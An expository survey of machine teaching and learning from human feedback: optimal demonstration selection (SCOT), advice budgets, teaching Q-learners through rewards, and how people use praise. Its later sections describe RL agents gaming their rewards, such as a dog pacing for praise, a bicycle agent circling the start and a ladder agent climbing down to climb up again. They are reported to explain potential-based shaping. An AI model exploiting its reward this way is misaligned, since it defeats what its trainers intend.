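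The algorithm did much better than this in four navigation tasks. In the first two, the agent had to reach a single goal across two kinds of terrain, which carried the same penalty in one task and very different penalties in the other. The algorithm needed only one demonstration for each. When the penalties were the same, it started the demonstration at the furthest point from which both routes to the goal were equally long. When they differed, it moved the start to where the extra length of one route balanced the extra penalty of the other. The other two tasks had two goals and needed more than one demonstration, because a single trip to one goal could also mean that the trainer disliked the other.

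Cakmak and Lopes compared these lessons with demonstrations from random starting points. To reach similar performance, the agent needed about 16 times as many random demonstrations in the first two tasks and 8 times as many in the others. Both kinds of demonstration followed the best policy, so the whole difference came from where they started. These ratios may not apply elsewhere, because they come from small maps with three features, where most starting points reveal little. Cakmak and Lopes also turned the principle into instructions for human trainers.

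### Why zero volume can leave uncertainty

The volume method can fail when two actions are equally good. Suppose a robot stands midway between a patch of dust and a patch of mud, and the task ends at the first patch it reaches. The trainer values both equally and demonstrates a trip to each. The first trip shows that dust is worth at least as much as mud, and the second shows the reverse, so their weights must be equal. Weight vectors with two equal entries form a flat sheet inside the cube. The sheet has no volume, so the random samples will practically never land on it, and the program counts zero surviving samples and stops before the agent has learned anything about vases.

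Brown and Niekum, who identified this problem, point out that the greedy step makes it worse, because once the trainer has demonstrated one of two equally good actions, demonstrating the other always reduces the volume most. In one of their examples, the program reports complete certainty although the agent has never seen what to do from the top right corner and has no evidence about which of two colours is worse.

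Sampling also becomes unreliable as the number of weights grows. If each new inequality halves the region, only about one sample in a million satisfies 20 of them. Even an exact volume would not tell the trainer when to stop, because the volume at which policy loss becomes acceptable differs from task to task. The lesson ends too soon if the threshold is too high, and the program never stops if it is too low.

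### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), Brown and Niekum's alternative to measuring volume, targets the set of all weights for which the trainer's policy is optimal. Except when there are ties or the reward is the same everywhere, any weights in this set give the agent a policy with no loss, so the trainer doesn't need to narrow the set further.

The program first uses the true weights to calculate the best policy and the feature counts that follow from each action. It then lists one inequality for each rejected action in each state. In the six-cell grid, five cells have three rejected moves each, which makes 15 inequalities. Most are redundant because others imply them. The program tests each inequality by removing it and using linear programming to check whether the rest still imply it. This leaves two of the 15.

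Next, the program generates a demonstration from each possible start and records which of the remaining inequalities it reveals. It picks the demonstration that reveals the most, then the one that reveals the most new ones, and so on until it has covered them all. In the six-cell grid, the demonstration from the top right corner reveals both inequalities, so one demonstration is enough. The program calculates the best policy only once and never simulates the agent's learning. A search through all possible sets of demonstrations would have to simulate that learning for every set, and with 81 possible starts there are more than $10^{24}$ sets.

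The greedy choice can still use more demonstrations than necessary. Suppose there are six inequalities and three available demonstrations. The first reveals inequalities 1, 2 and 3, the second reveals 4, 5 and 6, and the third reveals 1, 2, 4 and 5. The program picks the third because it reveals the most, and then needs both of the others to cover 3 and 6. The first two would have been enough. Brown and Niekum describe their guarantee as a factor of $1-1/e$, but that figure applies to covering as much as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. The standard guarantee for covering everything with as few demonstrations as possible is the logarithmic factor that Goldman and Kearns report.

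Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grid worlds with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, showing the right move in one cell. They also tested a version of SCOT that kept redundant inequalities, and pairs drawn at random from the best policy.

| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | States with a wrong action | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
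| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| SCOT, redundant inequalities kept | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.0 |

The volume method gave the shortest lessons only because it stopped before the agent had learned the task. More samples helped, but even after almost three hours of computation, the method chose half as many pairs as SCOT, and its policy loss was hundreds of times higher.

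SCOT's advantage looks smaller in comparison with random pairs. About the same number of randomly chosen pairs reduced the policy loss to 0.015, far below the volume method's best result. Most of SCOT's lead over the volume method in policy loss therefore came from giving enough demonstrations, and only a little from choosing them well. Careful choice mattered more for individual actions, since random pairs left the agent with a wrong action in 10% of states. Those mistakes evidently added little to the policy loss. One likely reason is that the hardest choices to infer are between options that are almost equally good. The same error in the weights could cause a much larger loss in another room.

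### Comparing the ideal trainer with an agent that asks

Once an agent has asked enough yes-or-no questions to identify a rule, its questions and their answers form a list of examples that fits only that rule. This list can't be shorter than the ideal lesson for that rule, so Goldman and Kearns conclude that no questioning strategy can guarantee success with fewer questions than the teaching dimension.

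Brown and Niekum used SCOT to estimate this limit for agents that infer rewards. In 100 random 10×10 grids, agents repeatedly chose a state and received a 20-step demonstration from it. One agent chose the state where it was most uncertain about the best action, measured by entropy. Another chose the state whose demonstration it expected to change its beliefs most. A third chose the state where its current best guess could lose the most reward, measured by the 95th percentile of policy loss under its beliefs. A fourth chose at random.

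All four learned at a similar rate at first. With more queries, the agent that followed entropy ended up no better than the one that chose at random, while the other two did better. The agent that considered policy loss came close to SCOT's sequence, even though it lacked the true reward function, which SCOT had. This supports the earlier argument that a query should be judged by its effect on behaviour. But SCOT's greedy sequence only approximates the best one, so coming close to it doesn't prove that an agent's questions are nearly perfect.

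For comparisons, the trainer's advantage is easier to calculate. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, consider an agent that learns which of two behaviours the trainer prefers. When the agent chooses the pair without knowing the answer, it learns at most 1 bit per comparison on average. A trainer who knows the answer can pick a pair that eliminates three quarters of the remaining weights, which gives the agent 2 bits. The trainer can always eliminate at least half, because any plane through the true weights divides the others into two parts, and the trainer can choose a pair that removes the larger part and only just keeps the true weights.

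In their simulations, an agent that chose its own pairs needed about 1.6 rounds per reward weight to reach a set level of agreement with the true weights, compared with about 0.8 when an ideal trainer chose them. The number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of weights in both cases, so an agent learning a reward function with 30 weights would need about 48 rounds on its own and 24 with the trainer. This gap is much smaller than the one in the threshold example.

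### What the ideal trainer has to know

SCOT starts from the true reward weights. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) states an assumption behind this kind of teaching, that the trainer can't give the agent the target parameters directly. A program that has the weights and can send them doesn't need to demonstrate anything. Human trainers can usually recognise a good route but couldn't write down the weights that make it good. SCOT is therefore more useful for measuring how hard a task is to teach than for guiding a person's next demonstration.

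The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the trainer and agent use the same features. If the trainer goes round a vase because it is fragile, but the agent's features record only that it is an obstacle, the agent will learn to avoid chairs as well. Larian and colleagues credit Haug and colleagues (2018) with studying teaching when the features don't match, and Tschiatschek and colleagues (2019) with studying agents that have their own preferences or constraints. Larian and colleagues' 2026 method still makes both assumptions.

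Their method removes two other restrictions of SCOT, which teaches only with demonstrations and only in one environment. Hierarchical SCOT first chooses a few environments that together can reveal every inequality, then chooses demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops within them. Larian and colleagues generated 50 rooms with the same reward function in each of two domains and kept ten from each domain for testing. In a plain grid world, the chosen lessons led to no policy loss in the unseen rooms, whichever kind of feedback the trainer used. In a grid with lava, the loss was close to zero. Choosing the same number of queries at random led to more loss in every case. The ideal trainer used only four to seven rooms on average in the plain grid.

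Errors are harder to accommodate because SCOT's guarantee applies to an agent that treats every demonstrated action as optimal. In the six-cell grid, a trainer who mistakenly drives across the grey cell from the top right corner gives the agent the opposite inequality, which permanently excludes the true weights. An agent that allows for mistakes would only lower their probability, but then no single demonstration could rule out any weights with certainty, and the shortest lesson may have to repeat demonstrations. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback and continuous environments as open problems.

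The best lesson also depends on the kind of agent. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that copies actions without inferring a reward. In one example, a board has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The agent should pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if several tie. An agent that memorised each board separately would need to see all 15,624 possible boards. This agent instead scores each slot as $w_1$ times its position plus $w_2$ times the number of edges, so two boards are enough to teach it the whole rule.

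On one board, the best diamonds tie and the trainer takes the one on the right, which shows that $w_1>0$. On the other, the diamond in slot 1 has one more edge than the diamond in slot 6, and the trainer takes the one in slot 1. This shows that one extra edge outweighs five positions, so $w_2>5w_1$. No two slots are more than five positions apart, so the agent will choose correctly on every other board. Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the smallest lesson for such agents is NP-hard in general, and that a greedy method finds one whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

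Real learners may not draw every conclusion that a demonstration supports. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this with the roles reversed, using a program based on SCOT to teach people how a robot behaves. SCOT's few demonstrations depend on fine distinctions that people can miss, so the researchers added easier ones first and removed visual clutter. Choosing simpler scenes that highlighted patterns improved people's predictions on difficult tests, but gradually increasing the difficulty had no strong effect. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) makes the more basic objection that when robots learn real tasks from novices, the learning method and the structure of the task are rarely defined clearly enough to calculate an optimal lesson.

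Even a trainer who knows exactly how the agent learns can lose track of what it has learned. Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four trainers who took turns of two rounds each and could not see what the others had taught. All four knew the true reward function, and each chose the best pair according to its own model of the agent, but some pairs repeated what the agent already knew. The agent needed about 1.1 rounds per weight instead of 0.8, so out-of-date models reduced the trainers' advantage over an agent that chose its own pairs by more than a third.

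## How should the choice change as the agent learns, and when should the trainer stay silent?

SCOT prepares the whole lesson before the agent sees it. A trainer can instead watch the agent and choose what to teach next based on its mistakes, as a driving instructor sets parking exercises for a pupil who can't park. Watching takes the trainer's time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what the trainer can learn from it.

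Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, compared a teacher who sees the learner's current guess before each example with one who knows only its first guess. For some learners, both teachers need the same number of examples. If the learner updates by a fixed rule with no randomness, a teacher who knows the rule and the first guess can calculate every later guess. Seeing the current guess also doesn't help if the learner's choice among the remaining hypotheses doesn't depend on that guess, because the teacher already knows which hypotheses remain.

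Watching the learner's guesses can help when the learner prefers to move to a nearby hypothesis and several are equally near. Suppose a robot has to learn which tile is its target, and the trainer can only signal that a tile is wrong. When the trainer rules out the robot's current guess, the robot switches to one of two adjacent tiles at random. A trainer who sees the new guess can rule out that tile next, while one who can't see it may have to rule out both. Chen and colleagues prove that, on a square grid with $n$ tiles on each side, the number of extra signals a trainer needs without watching grows at least in proportion to $n$.

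Human trainers can usually learn something by watching the agent, because they rarely know its initial beliefs and nobody can predict exactly what an agent that explores at random will do.

### Steering the agent's reward weights

Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that updates its reward weights after each demonstration. The agent compares what the trainer did with what it would have done from the same starting point:

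$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\big(\mu_t(s)-\mu_\xi\big)$$

Here $w_t$ are the agent's current weights, $\mu_t(s)$ are the feature counts it expects from start $s$ under its current policy, $\mu_\xi$ are the counts in the demonstration $\xi$, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the agent would cross more mud than the trainer did, its weight for mud goes down. If the expected counts match those in the demonstration, the weights don't change.

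One teacher program, OmniTeacher, has access to the agent's weights and update rule. It calculates how each available demonstration would change the weights and gives the one that would bring them nearest to the target.

Suppose the target weights are −1 for a vase and −0.5 for a patch of mud, the agent's weights are both zero, and $\eta$ is 0.5. From one start, the agent would drive over a vase that the trainer would avoid. Demonstrating the trainer's route changes the vase weight to −0.5 and reduces the distance to the target from 1.12 to 0.71. From another start, the agent would cross three patches of mud that the trainer would avoid. Demonstrating that route changes the mud weight to −1.5, which overshoots the target and increases the distance to 1.41. OmniTeacher therefore demonstrates avoiding the vase.

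Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations OmniTeacher needs grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable policy loss, so each tenfold reduction in the loss requires about the same number of extra demonstrations. The proof assumes that some demonstration always moves the weights almost directly toward the target, and that the agent's reward function can come close to reproducing the trainer's behaviour.

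Their other program, BboxTeacher, has no access to the agent's weights or update rule. It periodically tests the agent from every starting point, then demonstrates from the one where the agent's return differs most from the trainer's. In the example above, it would choose the mud, where the agent loses 1.5, over the vase, where the agent loses 1.

The researchers tested both programs in a driving simulator with 40 lanes of eight types. The agent could already avoid cars and stones, but it had to learn about grass, pedestrians and carpool lanes. OmniTeacher brought the weights to the target fastest, and BboxTeacher was much faster than a teacher that chose demonstrations at random. On the carpool lanes, BboxTeacher reduced policy loss more effectively than OmniTeacher because it chose demonstrations by that loss. It concentrated on lanes with features that were new to the agent.

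To do this, BboxTeacher tested the agent after every five demonstrations by having it drive five times from each of the 40 starts, or 200 drives per test. A human trainer following this procedure would have to watch an average of 40 test drives per demonstration.

The method also failed when the agent couldn't represent what the teacher wanted. In another experiment, driving in the reserved lane was good unless police were present. The agent had one weight per feature, so it could not learn this combination. BboxTeacher kept demonstrating the same type of lane because the loss there stayed highest, and the agent's overall loss was higher than with random demonstrations. Giving the agent a more flexible reward function solved the problem. A trainer should therefore consider both how large an error is and whether the last lesson reduced it.

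A teacher can also use tests to find out why a learner fails. In *Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026), a strong language model wrote short procedures for a weaker one that could take only a limited number of actions per task. The strong model formed hypotheses about why the weaker one failed and tested them, for example by giving it larger and larger inventories to restock. The weaker model completed 86.5% of new tasks with these procedures, 81.0% with procedures written from failed attempts without hypotheses or tests, and 75.0% with no procedures. The advantage of testing hypotheses over using failed attempts alone ranged from 0.8 to 10 percentage points across four runs, so its size is uncertain.

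The tests can help the teacher choose a better lesson. In one example, the simpler teacher told a small model to inspect each item's stock in turn, and the model completed none of the final inventory tasks. The teacher with hypotheses and tests told it to retrieve all the stock in one query, and it completed 92%. When Liu and Wu gave the teacher a false description of the learner, none of the 48 lessons it proposed improved performance on practice tasks.

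### Demonstrating something other than good performance

A good billiards player sets up easy next shots, so someone who watches only good play will rarely see a difficult shot. Walsh and Goschin (2012) use this example in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* to argue that a teacher should vary the policy it demonstrates. Their teacher program looks for the most informative examples, even if they don't help complete the task.

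They tested it in a simulated taxi world of five by five tiles, where the agent had to learn the conditions under which each action works. A teacher who only drove passengers to their destinations would never show a pickup failing, so the program deliberately tried actions that would fail. It also drove to corners, where one example could teach several things about walls. It taught the conditions for all actions in 63 steps, or 45 if the agent could assume that the teacher had left out nothing the agent needed. Such a lesson suits an agent that is learning how the world works, but an agent that simply copied its trainer would learn to repeat the failed pickups.

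The teacher also has to travel from one example to the next. Walsh and Goschin prove that finding the shortest lesson when travel counts is NP-hard, because it includes the problem of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Their program greedily picks a set of useful examples, then repeatedly goes to the nearest one left.

A teacher who watches the evidence accumulate can also end the lesson early. In another task, one action shifted a string of ten bits by one place, but the shift was unreliable for two of the bits, and the agent had to estimate how often it worked for each. A teacher who always gave enough trials for a statistical guarantee needed about 14,610 steps, while one who stopped as soon as the observed frequencies were close to the true ones needed 362. The agent can rely on so few trials only if it knows that the teacher stops for this reason.

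### Teaching a Q-learning agent through rewards

A trainer who teaches only through rewards can't teach the agent what to do in a state until the agent reaches it. In *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020) calculated how many steps a perfect teacher needs to teach a Q-learning agent a chosen policy. The teacher sees the agent's Q-table, knows its update rule and can give a reward of any size, so a single reward can move an action to the top or bottom of the agent's ranking.

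| What the teacher controls | Steps in the hardest case |
|---|---|
| Reward, agent's action and any next state | $S$ |
| Reward and any next state | $S(A-1)$ |
| Reward and choice among possible next states | order of $SAH\left(\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^D$ |
| Reward only | order of $SAH\left(\frac{1}{p_{\min}(1-\varepsilon)}\right)^D$ |

$S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of an episode. In this table, $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the agent explores instead of taking the action with the highest Q-value. $D$ is the number of moves needed to reach the most remote state, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any possible transition.

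For the cleaning robot, with 256 states and four moves, the first two rows give 256 and 768 steps. A teacher who controls the robot's moves can make it take the right one once and reward it. Without that control, the teacher may have to punish three wrong moves before the robot tries the right one. Random exploration doesn't change this worst-case average, because the robot sometimes finds the right move early but also wastes visits on moves the teacher has already punished.

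The number of steps grows much faster when the robot has to travel to each state. Suppose a tile is 14 moves from the start and any wrong move ruins the attempt. A robot that explores 10% of the time completes the route in $0.9^{14}$, or about 23%, of attempts, so the teacher needs about 4.4 attempts for each visit. If the robot explores 30% of the time, the teacher needs about 147. If each correct move also works only half the time, these numbers rise by a factor of $2^{14}$, or 16,384. Most tasks make it easier to recover from a mistake. For example, a cleaning robot that strays by one tile can usually turn back. Still, exploration, which an agent needs when learning alone, can slow down teaching even when the teacher is perfect.

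Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, NavTeach, teaches a route to a state before teaching the right action there. It may reward moves that are wrong in the final policy in order to lead the agent to a remote state that needs teaching. It finishes teaching the states at the ends of the routes before those nearer the start, so that teaching later routes doesn't disrupt what the agent has already learned.

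The agent's policy can get worse during this process, so a trainer who used the one-step formula from the first section would reject some of the necessary rewards. A teacher who plans ahead, like the one Peltola and colleagues studied, can accept a temporarily worse policy.

Demonstrations avoid much of this work by showing the agent the right action, so it doesn't have to try the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues conclude that teaching by demonstration generally needs the fewest steps, followed by teaching through rewards and then learning alone. A person with a praise key and a punishment key has much less control than any teacher in the table. The researchers leave open how many steps a teacher needs if the size of each reward is limited.

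### Putting tasks in order

A trainer can also choose the next task to give the agent the right experience. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2020) found that agents learned faster from an ordered curriculum of demonstrations than from a random teacher. The experiments included a real robot learning from a person.

Order can matter even when the examples are independent. In *Stop replacing salt with sugar!*, Kondylidis, Rafanelli and colleagues (2025) taught an agent to substitute ingredients in recipes, giving it the most representative and least redundant examples first. The agent reached half its full performance after 100 of the roughly 50,000 training examples. A dataset stood in for the human trainer. The agent also used general knowledge about food, so the order explains only part of the result.

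Starting with a simpler task can make the full task harder to learn. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) trained agents to play Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Some agents first practised for 150 games without the power pellets that let the player briefly eat ghosts. In the full game, these agents failed to improve on their own because they had already learned to give the relevant features little weight. They improved quickly with advice from a teacher program.

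### Where to spend one piece of advice

Suppose the trainer can correct the cleaning robot only once, and the robot is about to visit three places where it could make a mistake. The expected loss at each place is the chance of an error there multiplied by the loss it would cause.

| Place | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Top of the stairs | 5% | 20 | 1.0 |
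| Beside a vase | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |

Advice prevents the most expected loss beside the vase, although the most likely error is on the open floor and the most harmful one is on the stairs. If the effort of giving advice exceeds 1.5, silence is better in all three places.

This calculation assumes that the robot visits each place once. If the robot remembers the advice, the trainer should also multiply each result by the number of visits on which the advice would help. With ten visits to the open floor, one to the stairs and two to the vase, the totals are 6.0, 1.0 and 3.0, so the open floor becomes the best choice.

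But ten visits also give the robot more chances to find the right move itself. If it would find it after two visits to the open floor, advice there is worth only 1.2, and advice about the vase is again the best choice. The trainer should count only the visits before the robot would have corrected itself.

### Experiments with an advice budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a trained program that could tell another agent which action to take, but only a limited number of times. They measured a state's importance by the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

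$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

The teacher calculates this gap from its own Q-values, which are more accurate than the learner's. In Pac-Man, it could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. The researchers compared four ways of spending them:

- Early advising gives advice in every state until the budget runs out.
- Importance advising waits for states where the gap exceeds a threshold.
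- Mistake correcting also requires the learner to announce its next action, and gives advice only if that action is wrong.
- Predictive advising does the same, but guesses the learner's action from its past behaviour.

In Pac-Man, mistake correcting worked best or tied for best. Importance advising usually beat early advising, but by a smaller margin than mistake correcting did. Predictive advising matched mistake correcting for some learners, but it fell slightly below importance advising for one type, whose actions the teacher predicted with only 61% accuracy. In Mountain Car, with a budget of 100, the teacher's predictions were right only about half the time, and predictive advising brought little or no benefit over simpler methods.

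These comparisons somewhat favour the more selective methods, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each and reported the best, while early advising had no threshold to adjust.

The importance measure also differs from the loss in the cleaning example, because it compares the best action with the worst, which the agent may never consider. Suppose three moves have values of 10, 9.9 and −50, and the agent is only deciding between the first two. The importance is 60, but the agent's likely mistake would lower the value by only 0.1. Mistake correcting doesn't solve this problem, because it uses the same threshold and adds only a check for whether the announced action is wrong.

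The best time to give advice depended on the learner. Agents with a simple policy to learn benefited most when the teacher spent nearly all its advice in the first ten games. Agents with more capable features did better when a teacher with the same features spread the advice over 20 to 100 games, depending on the method. Some of these capable agents learned from weaker teachers and later outperformed them, but those teachers had to give their advice early.

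Advice may have little lasting effect if the agent's initial Q-values are too high. Suppose every Q-value starts at 10, the learning rate is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The trainer advises the robot to move right, which earns no immediate reward and leads to a tile whose highest Q-value is also 10. The update lowers the Q-value for "right" to 9.5 while the other moves stay at 10, so the robot will try all of them before repeating the advised move. Torrey and Taylor started their agents with low Q-values to avoid this delay.

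A single piece of advice may also be too little when outcomes are noisy. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) therefore let agents choose between exploring, asking for advice and reusing earlier advice. Agents that could reuse advice learned significantly better than those using existing methods without reuse.

Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that a teacher's average score is an incomplete guide to the quality of its advice, and that how much the score varies relative to that average also matters.

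### Counting the time spent watching

An advice budget limits how often a trainer speaks, but not how long the trainer spends watching for a good moment. Amir and colleagues measured this attention in Pac-Man, using a trained program as the teacher. When the teacher monitored constantly and corrected mistakes in important states, the learner scored an average of 3,056 points after 200 training games, against 2,688 with the next best method. But the teacher had to assess 72,382 states before its budget ran out, compared with at most 6,359 when the learner decided when to ask.

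The researchers then split the decision between the learner and the teacher. The learner called the teacher when its own Q-values suggested that a state was important, and the teacher gave advice only if the state really was important and the learner was about to make a mistake. The learner often called unnecessarily but missed few important states. Scores were similar, and the teacher assessed 64,711 states, about 11% fewer. However, the teaching period grew to 140 games, compared with 50 or 90 under constant monitoring (the paper gives both figures).

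The saving was much larger when learners had practised alone for 300 games instead of 100. In that case, the teacher assessed about 92,000 fewer states than under constant monitoring, and teaching lasted only ten games longer. The trainer's situation determines whether the number of states or the length of the lesson matters more. Someone in a self-driving car is there anyway but may not want to watch the road constantly. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot would prefer a shorter session.

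Learners that asked for help when uncertain (when their Q-values were close together) did worse than learners that asked at random. Close Q-values can mean that the learner doesn't know which action is best, but also that the choice makes little difference. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports that an uncertainty-based agent in a driving simulator failed to ask for help when the car in front turned suddenly, and kept asking in places where it already drove well. Language models can also ask for help too rarely. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), leading models could pause to consult an adviser but rarely did.

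### When exploration is worth more than advice

Staying silent is a good choice when mistakes do little harm and the agent can discover the better action itself. Amir and colleagues expect their importance measure to work poorly in tasks such as mapping new territory, where the agent can reverse almost any move. In such tasks, a trainer gains little by preventing individual errors, and the agent may discover something the trainer doesn't know.

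Advice also has no immediate value if the agent would have acted the same way without it. Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AdviSD*, describe a language model that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier when booking. Correct, detailed advice about the search may change nothing, while advice to look up the identifier fixes the error. Their adviser, a smaller language model, can abstain before each step. The researchers trained it on the outcome of every task, but added corrections only where its advice seemed likely to affect the other model's behaviour, or where it had abstained and advice might have helped. This adviser scored 2.5 to 4.9 points higher than one that received the same number of randomly chosen corrections.

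Sometimes the trainer's action is no better than the agent's. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to take over when its progress stalled. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A trainer who is unsure of the right action should therefore expect less benefit from intervening. But if the trainer waits for clear evidence of failure, the harmful action may already be several steps in the past. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models this delay with supervisors who take over only after recent errors add up to more than they will tolerate.

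Advice given before any problem appears can do more harm than silence. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers advised an agent to go up whenever it was on a ladder by raising the Q-value of that action. The agent learned to keep climbing down so that it could climb up again. In a block-stacking task, the agent instead asked an expert about situations where it was having trouble. It then earned higher rewards and learned more steadily than an agent without advice.

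## Do people reward and punish to inform an agent or to motivate it?

A Q-learning agent treats praise as one more reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether untrained people use praise that way. They asked 18 people to play a game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learned to bake a cake by Q-learning. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each.

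The players could not tell Sophie what to do, but at any moment they could drag the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1. Clicking on an object first marked the reward as being about that object. The researchers included this option only to find out what the players meant, and the algorithm ignored it, treating every reward as one for the robot's whole situation. The researchers paid players according to how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards, and all but one of the players managed to teach the task.

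Many players used rewards to guide the next action of the robot, Sophie. For eight players, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object the robot had last used. Fifteen of the 18 sometimes rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of the robot. Nothing the robot had done deserved that reward, so the players probably meant "use this next". But a Q-learning agent attributes a reward to the action it has just taken, so such a hint can strengthen the wrong action.

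Players also praised more than they punished, with positive rewards making up 69.8% of the total on average. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so the robot's progress doesn't explain this. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from praise. Others may have given up on punishment because it had no visible effect.

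Finally, players changed their feedback as they came to understand the robot. Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as the session went on, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters. Players said they had realised that their feedback was working even when the robot didn't react at once. Many also stopped sending messages about objects after noticing that these had no special effect. (A software fault interrupted four sessions, so some of the analyses cover only 13 players.)

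### Two ways to interpret praise

A trainer who wants to motivate an agent expects it to like praise and work out how to get more, while a trainer who wants to inform it expects it to take praise as evidence that its last move was right. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) described one learner for each expectation.

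The reward-maximising learner values an action by the feedback it brings now and later:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=f_t+\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma f_{t+1}+\gamma^2 f_{t+2}+\dots\big]$$

Here $f_t$ is the trainer's feedback after step $t$, and the learner takes the action with the highest value. The signal-reading learner instead asks which policy $\pi^*$ the trainer has in mind. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the history $h_t$ of states, actions and feedback:

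$$P(\pi^*\mid h_t)\;\propto\;P(\pi^*)\prod_{i=0}^{t}P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

In each state it takes the action that is most likely to be the trainer's choice, adding up the probabilities of all the policies that agree on that action:

$$\pi_{\text{signal}}(s)=\arg\max_a\sum_{\pi^*:\,\pi^*(s)=a}P(\pi^*\mid h_t)$$

In Ho and colleagues' version, feedback $f$ between −1 and 1 has likelihood $1/(1+e^{-2f})$ if the action was right and $1/(1+e^{2f})$ if it was wrong. Praise of 0.5 is about 2.7 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. If the learner considers three actions equally likely to be right, praising one of them raises its probability from 33% to 58%. Feedback of zero is equally likely either way, so this learner learns nothing from silence, although other agents can.

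When the task is a single choice, such as which lever to press, both learners repeat the praised action, so a trainer can treat them alike. They can behave differently once the task has several steps.

### How praise can create a loop

Suppose a trainer wants a dog to walk along a path and into a house. The trainer gives 0.5 for each step towards the house and 1 for going in, and ignores steps away from it. The dog is now on the tile beside the door, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Going in earns 1 and ends the lesson. Stepping back earns nothing, but the dog can then earn 0.5 by stepping forward again. Pacing back and forth for ever is worth

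$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{1-0.9^2}\approx 2.37$$

so a reward-maximising dog never goes in. Such a loop, which returns the agent to where it started and pays more than finishing the task, is a *positive reward cycle*. The signal-reading learner avoids it, because every reward in the example tells it that moving towards the house is right.

Whether looping is worthwhile also depends on the learner. This dog would go in if $\gamma$ were below about 0.78, because it would give the later praise too little weight. A TAMER agent would also go in, because it considers only immediate praise. If the effort of each step subtracted 0.25 from the dog's reward, two steps of pacing would leave it with no net gain.

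Programmers make the same mistake. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes researchers who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. The agent described earlier that kept climbing down its ladder to climb back up had a similar problem.

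Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra rewards. Giving an agent extra rewards to guide its learning is called *shaping*. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

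In the dog example, suppose the tile beside the door has a potential of 0.5, and the house and the tile behind have a potential of zero. The only other reward is 1 for going in. Stepping onto the tile gives 0.45, and stepping off it in either direction gives −0.5. From beside the door, going in is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while pacing forever is worth −0.5. Without shaping, the two options would be worth 1 and 0. Shaping lowers both values by 0.5, so going in is still better by exactly 1.

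The same happens in every task. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines the best Q-values shows that the new best Q-values are $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so their order doesn't change. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse, that an extra reward of any other form can make a worse policy look best in some environments. Potentials based on distance to the goal, or on the number of subgoals reached, substantially reduced learning time.

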